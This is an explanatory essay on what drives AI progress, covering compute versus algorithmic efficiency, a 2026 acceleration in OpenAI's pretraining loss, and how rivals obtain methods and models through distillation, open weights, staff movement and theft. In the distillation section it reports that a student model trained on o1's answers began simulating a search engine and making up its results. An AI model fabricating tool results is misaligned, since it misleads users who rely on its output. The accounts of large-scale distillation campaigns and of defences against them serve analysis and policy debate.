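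Because *C* and *A* multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. If compute grows 4.5 times a year and efficiency grows 3 times, effective compute grows 13.5 times. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which makes it possible to divide up the growth:

ln 13.5 = ln 4.5 + ln 3, or roughly 2.60 = 1.50 + 1.10.

Compute supplies 1.50 of the 2.60, or about 58 per cent, and better methods supply the other 42 per cent.

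These rates are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the rate for efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates, which range from a factor of about 1.1 to 300 a year. Its own best guess, which covers all stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, its share of the growth is 40 per cent at the best guess, 68 per cent if efficiency grows twofold and 28 per cent if it grows 50-fold, so either source could be the larger.

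*A* also covers more than better ideas. It includes everything that makes a given amount of arithmetic more productive, such as better data. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10 times a year, efficiency would have grown about a millionfold between them, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Much of it may come from data. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate artificial text aimed at the skills they want, and spend billions on data from outside suppliers. Distillation also counts as a gain from data. Anyone can copy a published idea for free, but commissioning data costs money and generating it takes compute, so part of the efficiency measured by *A* is something that rich developers buy.

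### An estimate from two hundred test results

The best-known statistical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, Wikitext and the Penn Treebank. Each result measures the model's *loss*, which is its error in predicting text it hasn't seen.

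A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size *N* and the amount of text *D* it trained on. Ho and colleagues added the year of publication, *Y*:

L = L₀ + a·e^(−g(Y−Y₀)) / N^α + b·e^(−h(Y−Y₀)) / D^β.

Here *L₀* is a floor that no model can get below. The two fractions shrink as models get bigger and are trained on more text, and the exponentials shrink them further with every year after the starting year *Y₀*. Any improvement not explained by size or data counts as progress in methods. For example, if a 2020 model beats a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the difference is attributed to better methods.

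Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. They concluded that growth in compute contributed even more than these efficiency gains to the improvement over the period they studied.

The test results are noisy, and the study covers only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that another estimate based on this assumption might overstate the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

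### Gains that appear only at large scale

A formula of this kind can't identify which ideas produced the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested particular innovations, such as a newer procedure for adjusting the weights and a newer way of encoding word order, by training small language models with and without them and measuring how much compute each one saved. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times over the decade, at least 290 times more than the small-scale evidence could explain.

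Most of the missing gain seems to come from a change in *architecture*, the basic design of the network. The older LSTM design reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets the model use all the earlier tokens directly. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶.

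The advantage grows because a Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Suppose that the loss above the floor is *aC*^(−p) for a Transformer and *bC*^(−q) for an LSTM, with *p* larger than *q*. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, the LSTM needs a larger amount *C′*, and setting the two losses equal gives

C′/C = k · C^(p/q − 1), where k = (b/a)^(1/q).

The two measurements imply that the Transformer's compute saving grows with scale, as compute raised to the power of about 0.42, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 2.6. If *p* and *q* were equal, the proportion saved would be the same at every scale. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a saving of roughly 14,000 times, while Epoch AI reads more than 20,000 from the study's fitted curves.

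Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gain from better methods at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, the switch would account for a factor of about 760 and everything else for a factor of about 13. Most of the remainder comes from the "Chinchilla" rebalancing of 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers were training models that were too large on too little text. On this account, methods improve through long stretches of minor refinement and a few big jumps.

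At 10¹⁶ operations, the whole decade's algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. Because progress depends on scale, a published method can improve *A* most for whoever has the most chips, rather than equally for everyone, as was assumed earlier in Romer's equation. Suppose one laboratory has ten times the compute of another, and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers on the same day. The gap between them, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each one, grows from 10 times to about 26.

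Most developers seriously trying to follow the leaders, though, face a smaller penalty than the figure for tiny runs suggests. An H100 performs 10¹⁶ operations in about half a minute, and a hundred of them can perform about 10²³ in a month. A university or small company can therefore train at a scale where the Transformer has an enormous advantage. But a competitor with a hundred thousand chips may gain more from the next such idea.

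All this depends on a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about a millionth of the scale at which the largest gains supposedly appear. The experiments also leave out better data and everything that happens after pretraining. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online critique, lists many newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. One is the fine-grained mixture of experts in DeepSeek-V3, where each token passes through only 8 of 256 specialised parts of a layer, plus one shared part. The list doesn't show how much compute these techniques save, but it does make it risky to assume that progress since 2023 has been as concentrated as it was before.

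### The sharp fall in loss in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. He also published OpenAI's own measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5, data of a kind that few companies share. All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training.

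The unit is *log-perplexity*, the average over a text of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, a model at 0.91 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent, and one at 0.76 about 47 per cent.

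*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to this record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict that each year's improvement will be smaller than the last if effective compute grows at a steady rate, because each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the loss remaining above the floor. If the measurements are sound, effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining must have started to grow much faster. The measurements can't show whether the company used more chips or better methods, because loss depends only on the product of the two.

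In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks that gains from more compute and better ideas arrived at the same time, after a long delay. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research and its stock of chips kept growing. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then use its accumulated ideas and spare chips in several larger runs within a few months. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim that it is certain.

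The numbers fit this account fairly well. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released about four months apart. The slow trend would take more than three years to produce the same drop. Loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. So "seven times faster" compares a burst of progress with a period of almost none, and part of the burst may have been catching up.

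The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the pattern. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

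Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from such later training and the shift to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models were a new idea, but training and running them also takes a lot of compute.

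A sevenfold acceleration in loss needn't mean a sevenfold acceleration in what models can do, and broader measures of capability give a less dramatic picture of 2026. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but reasoning models drove it. In December, METR researchers tried to explain why OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend while two general capability indices don't. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

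Google's evidence favours compute more clearly. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on an internal capability index, and Google credited more compute and organisational investment (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI now automates parts of the work.

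Google also acts on this view. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview that Google's cloud business gives up short-term revenue so that frontier research can have the chips (龙玥, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn). Google does this even though few companies have more computing power. But Pichai added that some scarcity of computing power is good for researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient algorithms.

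### Do ideas themselves need compute?

Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments on chips, so the two factors in the equation E = C × A, compute and methods, are not independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents doing research need compute to run on, and that a shortage of compute for training could also hold back progress. If ideas depend heavily on experiments, a country with more chips will also tend to have more ideas.

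Economists describe this dependence with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If the price of compute falls by 1 per cent relative to researchers' pay, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will raise its compute per researcher by about σ per cent. A high σ means that either input can easily stand in for the other. A common formula for research output *R*, with research labour *L* and experimental compute *K*, is

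R = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and experimental compute, and produces one unit of research. Its labour then grows, perhaps because it adds AI agents, while its experimental compute stays the same.

| Research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = ½ | Output if σ is close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
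| 100 | 30 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 1 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and talent, is above 1, enough talent can make up for any shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of compute limits progress no matter how much talent is added.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for frontier AI research. Its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments, they are strong complements, with σ close to 0.

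The two models differ in their assumptions about what researchers need compute for. The baseline counts all research compute equally. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories bought far more of it per researcher, which suggests that compute can easily replace researchers. The alternative assumes that useful experiments must be comparable in size to the best current models. If a laboratory's compute grows tenfold while a frontier model becomes ten times as expensive to train, the laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before. Under this assumption, experiments have not become cheap, and the evidence for easy substitution disappears. Whitfill and Wu had too little data on research compute and wages to determine which model is right.

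Scale dependence gives some support to the alternative, because a laboratory that can afford only small runs may wrongly discard an innovation that helps only in large ones. Yet Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's faster improvement in very small runs by looking at how its advantage changed with scale. Some innovations developed in small experiments also work in large runs. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights, was a contribution to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, and the developers of Kimi K2 later used it at frontier scale. Most likely, researchers can find and screen many ideas in small runs but need large ones to learn which ideas keep working. σ would then lie somewhere between Whitfill and Wu's two results and vary with the kind of idea.

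A laboratory can also save compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in 20 AI models on eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran every experiment so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use at most 40 H100-hours, the equivalent of running one H100 chip for 40 hours. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

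The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the compute to reach the same scores, an advantage of 2.3 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores, however, are improving no faster than before.

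Such a model would help a laboratory that is short of chips, but it would help a well-supplied one by the same factor. A 2.3-fold gain would give a follower with a tenth of the leader's experimental compute the equivalent of 23 per cent of it, but only if the leader didn't use such a model too, which it presumably can. The test also can't settle the argument about frontier-scale experiments, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s gets through 40 H100-hours of work in about a second and a half.

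Chips can't replace researchers without limit either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α and only people can do the rest. If the tasks are complements, with σ now measuring how easily one can replace another, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

however much effective compute is available. With σ = ½, AI that can do half the tasks raises capacity to at most 4 times what the human researchers *L* would supply, and AI that can do nine tenths raises it to at most 100 times. Under these assumptions, a country with vast data centres and few researchers would remain limited by its people until AI could do nearly everything they do.

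### Why neither input has a true share

The 58 per cent figure is compute's share of growth measured in logarithms, not its share of today's capability. In the example, effective compute rises from 1 to 13.5, an increase of 12.5. More compute alone would have added 3.5, and better methods alone 2. The other 7 appears only when both improve together, so it can't be credited to either one. Logarithms divide it consistently, but that division is an accounting convention.

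When the gains from better methods depend on scale, even the logarithmic shares depend on whether compute or methods are added first, and both orders are valid. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Using the 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so effective compute has grown tenfold. Adding the compute first gives a factor of 3 and leaves about 3.3 for the methods, which makes compute's share 48 per cent. But at the old scale, the new methods multiply effective compute by only 2.5. Adding them first leaves a factor of 4 for compute, which makes its share 60 per cent.

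Davidson wants to know whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed stock of chips, so measuring new methods at the old scale makes sense. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, which would make the distortion small. The distortion can be very large when a comparison spans a decade, like the one between LSTMs and modern Transformers.

The two inputs also influence each other. If compute stopped growing, researchers would probably discover better methods more slowly, because they would have fewer experiments to learn from. If methods stopped improving, companies would have less reason to buy chips. Nobody can therefore predict from a 58 per cent share what would happen if one input stopped growing.

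The share of progress that comes from better methods also doesn't determine which country leads. Even if that share is 90 per cent, *A* cancels out between two countries that use the same methods, and Romer's point about the owner of more chips still holds. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips can catch up only if its methods are ten times as efficient, and it would have to keep them secret.

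## How do ideas and models reach those who did not develop them?

A better method is hard to keep secret. Rivals can read a company's papers, study its products, hire its researchers, download any weights it publishes, train on its models' answers or steal its files. Some of these channels give a rival a finished model but not the ability to build the next one, while others give the ability but no model.

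### Papers and products

Rivals can read published research for free, and they use it quickly. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the Transformer a year after Google published the design. American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers on its own inventions, including a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and a way to reduce the memory a model needs for a long text.

A product shows other developers that something is possible, even when its own developer publishes nothing about it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put effort into it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information. OpenAI released o1, the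 first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that the most famous of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1.

Followers still have to work out a lot for themselves. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and they could skip many of those experiments if they could learn the results from papers and products. Copying also takes time, because even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the leader's methods will be 1.8 times as efficient as the copied one by the time that model is ready.

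The leading companies publish less than they did. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of text it trained on. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the size, the data, the hardware and the amount of compute, and cited competition and safety as reasons. With o1, OpenAI also began to hide part of the product's output, by showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Google's Gemini at first displayed its full reasoning and then stopped. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

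Some followers are secretive as well. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) scored the transparency of seven attempts to reproduce o1, using a 100-point scale. Their own two projects scored 76 and 79, and the other five scored 33 or less. DeepSeek's preview model scored 20, though the company published a detailed paper on R1 two months later.

A company can only partly close this channel. It can stop publishing papers, but it can't sell a product without showing what the product does.

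### People who change jobs

Researchers who leave a lab take their tacit knowledge with them. Much of it concerns what didn't work, which papers seldom report. If they know that a promising method fails at large scale, their new employer can avoid spending compute on testing it. Knowledge can spread quickly this way. Founders from Google DeepMind and Meta started the French company Mistral AI in spring 2023 and published the weights of a competitive small model that September.

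Researchers who change employers can't legally take their old employer's files with them, or its chips. They are also expensive to hire. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around 350,000 dollars a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and 100,000 to 200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of roughly two to one after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Movement between employers spreads knowledge in both directions, but the companies with the most money are well placed to gain from it.

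Employers have few ways to keep staff from leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor, although it protects trade secrets. A government can restrict visas and travel, but a country that turns away foreign researchers also loses whatever they would have brought.

### What an open-weight release leaves out

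People who download open weights can run the model and train it further, but they usually can't recreate it from scratch. Most releases, including DeepSeek-R1, come without the training data.

Huang and colleagues' transparency checklist suggests what else may be missing. It lists the source of every dataset and how the developers filtered it, the training code, all the settings, and *ablation studies*, in which researchers remove one component at a time to measure what it contributes. The weights are one of more than twenty items. Someone with only the weights can't correct a mistake in the original data and retrain the model, and has to guess which of the model's features made it good. A few releases include much more. For example, the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for Olmo 3 along with its weights.

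Open weights can help a richer or more advanced country too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently but used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so a Chinese model was legally easier to use.

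A developer can't take back weights it has published, but it can stop publishing new ones, and Alibaba appears to be doing so for its best models. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that the company promised in August 2026 to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, within about a week. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out in November with closed weights.

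One closed flagship model isn't enough to show a trend, and Epoch AI points out that companies have changed their minds about openness in both directions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, and Meta later moved towards closed ones. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1's success. Still, only a few companies supply open models near the frontier, and they are free to stop. A company that overtakes its rivals also has more to lose by giving its best model away.

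### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a set of questions. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical set has around a million, and that good questions are now often harder to get than good answers. The developer sends each question to a stronger model, the *teacher*, and saves the answer, preferably with the reasoning that led to it.

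The developer then discards the teacher's wrong answers. In mathematics, it can find them by comparing each answer with a known result, and in programming by running the code. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 30 per cent of its attempts and the developer asks eight times, at least one answer will be correct 94 per cent of the time. The filtered answers can therefore be much better than the teacher's average.

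Finally, the developer trains the weaker model, the *student*, to predict the teacher's answers token by token. For a question *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, training reduces

Loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the student's probability for each token. This is log-perplexity again, added up over the teacher's answer instead of averaged. A token that the student considered unlikely, with a probability of 0.1, adds 2.3 to the loss. One it gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most where its predictions differ most from the teacher's text.

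Distillation in the older, stricter sense uses more information than the teacher's text. At each step the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Companies that sell access to a closed model don't normally reveal them, so outsiders have to learn from the text alone. With an open-weight teacher, they can use either method.

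*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, uses a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University as an example. Huang and colleagues wanted to show how easily others could copy OpenAI's o1, and to criticise developers who did so without admitting it. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers to mathematical problems in which the model reconsidered and corrected its own work, and used GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, to translate them into Chinese. They then trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 pairs of questions and answers in the two languages.

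The student model improved on subjects it hadn't been trained on. Three experts marked its answers to 100 general questions, and its average score rose from 82 to 88 out of 100 on one half of the set and from 77 to 87 on the other. The training taught it to reason at length but added no new facts. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 10.6 per cent before the training and 10.4 per cent after. Its score on a Chinese test fell from 69 to 63 per cent, partly because it had begun to simulate using a search engine and make up the results.

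In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a mathematical version of Qwen on tens of thousands of distilled answers. It solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12. Huang and colleagues present this as surpassing o1-preview, but a difference of one problem proves little. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) notes that the distilled answers actually came from o1-mini, which solved 21.

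### What students fail to learn

Early models trained on a stronger model's answers mostly learned its style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained this way on ChatGPT imitated its style well but improved little on harder tasks. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose training used about 450,000 requests to GPT-3.5. It did better than earlier imitators but still trailed GPT-3.5 in complex reasoning.

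A model trained on another model's output learns more when that output includes the reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on material from three commercial models. When trained on questions and final answers alone, it solved 3 per cent of a set of primary-school word problems. When the training material included the commercial models' reasoning, it solved 52 to 55 per cent. On harder competition problems, including the reasoning raised its score only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent. Evidently, a small model can learn to work through simple problems much more easily than it can learn to solve difficult ones.

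The student's size also matters. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with students of various sizes that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The comparison uses the AIME, MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
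| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. (GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would earn about 25 per cent.) A developer who advertises only the MATH score could make the copy look much closer to its teacher than it is. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models often do better on the tests their developers had in mind than in general.

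A model trained on another model's output can also learn a narrower way of working. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an open model trained on records of Claude fixing software bugs. The open model used every type of action that Claude did, but with less variety.

Reinforcement learning limits distillation the most, because a student model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's attempts contain that model's mistakes, not the student's. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, and Lambert points out that a developer has to do it on its own hardware. Distillation can give a student a good start in a field where its developer has little data, such as advanced physics. The developer then still has to generate more data, filter it and run reinforcement learning at length. Lambert concludes that distillation contributes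 less to the final result than it did before developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. Lambert disagrees, pointing out that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert attributes this largely to how well Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from Opus. Filtering helps explain how a student can surpass its teacher, since the student trains only on the teacher's best outputs. A student can also have several teachers. But if no teacher ever solves a problem, the student has no correct answer to learn from, and its developer must find another way to make progress.

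### What the documents show about China

For the November 2026 story, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Researchers described using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the training material.

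In one of these papers, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the material and trained smaller Qwen models on it. In another, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing a programming job among several AI agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they don't tell companies to distil American models.

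A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation makes economic sense because a team short of computing power can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times. Lambert similarly calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. The answers come from American chips, so a Chinese developer that buys the answers is in effect importing some of the work of hardware it can't buy.

The documents are good evidence that the practice exists and of how people do it, but they can't show what proportion of developers rely on it or how much worse Chinese models would be without it. They are also somewhat out of date. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, estimates that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after researchers do it. Companies that break a supplier's terms of service also have an obvious reason not to publish at all.

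### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

American companies have more direct evidence, because they can see who is using their models. In February 2026 OpenAI told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation (The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*).

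Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The developers mostly sought skills in which Claude was strong, such as programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

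Lambert estimated that the exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, would total 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of its training, so MiniMax, at least, had enough to improve a model noticeably. At an assumed price of ten dollars per million tokens, all the exchanges together would have cost between 1.5 and 4 million dollars, very little by the standards of frontier training. DeepSeek, the best-known of the companies and the first named in Anthropic's statement, had the fewest exchanges, and its 150,000 were too few to matter much.

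In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to the Reuters report on AsiaOne.

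Most outside analysts are closer to the second view. Kyle Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so far and that American researchers recognise Chinese laboratories' published innovations as genuine. Cheung, who strongly criticises distillation, calls its role important but "not decisive". Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers.

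Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the general abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, and that the reduction is much larger for narrow skills. This would narrow a tenfold gap in compute without closing it. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is patchy. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of what its developers did differently.

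The US official and the people close to Chinese developers could both be right. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute might gain a factor of four from distillation and a factor of 2.5 from its own engineering, which together would close the gap. On a logarithmic scale, distillation would account for 60 per cent of that gain, making it the main reason the company caught up. It would also be one factor among several, since without its own engineers the company would still be behind by a factor of 2.5.

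Nobody has published an experiment that trains the same frontier model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, which would settle the question. The parties also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls, and it argues in its statement that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so isn't evidence that the controls have failed. People who work with Chinese developers have their own reasons to credit Chinese engineering.

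Even the facts about a single model are in dispute. The September advisory lists Anthropic's Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to affect K3 much. Moonshot may well have collected answers from Fable 5 and used most of them for a later model.

The company that owns the teacher model is best able to stop distillation, but it can't do so completely while it sells access. It can ban accounts, although Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 at once. It can also alter the model's output. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine such defences against student models in mathematics, programming and other tasks. Only one clearly worked, and only in mathematics, where removing the teacher's reasoning made distillation less than half as effective. A company could sell only finished products, with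 no direct access to its models, but Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling access soon.

### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, without the losses of distillation. They don't get the training data or the know-how unless they steal those too, and they need chips to run the model. When the owner releases a better model, the thief has to break in again to get it.

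Model weights have already leaked from a company. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum, and Meta couldn't get them back. Staff can also take secrets other than weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The files in that case described the chips and data centres on which Google trains its models, which suggests that there are secrets worth stealing in AI hardware too.

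Companies can make theft much harder. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sorts defences into five levels by the attacker they are meant to stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND's researchers thought that protection against the most capable states would take considerably more investment over several years. A company's defences may therefore stop an ordinary criminal group but not an intelligence service, so theft, unlike an open release, could bring a frontier model to one powerful rival and nobody else.

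### Can a follower take the lead by copying?

A developer can't distil, download, steal or reverse-engineer a model that doesn't exist yet, so copying alone can at best bring it level with the leader. Epoch AI concludes that only a developer's own innovations give it a chance of overtaking, and doubts that companies with little compute will innovate faster than those with a lot. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

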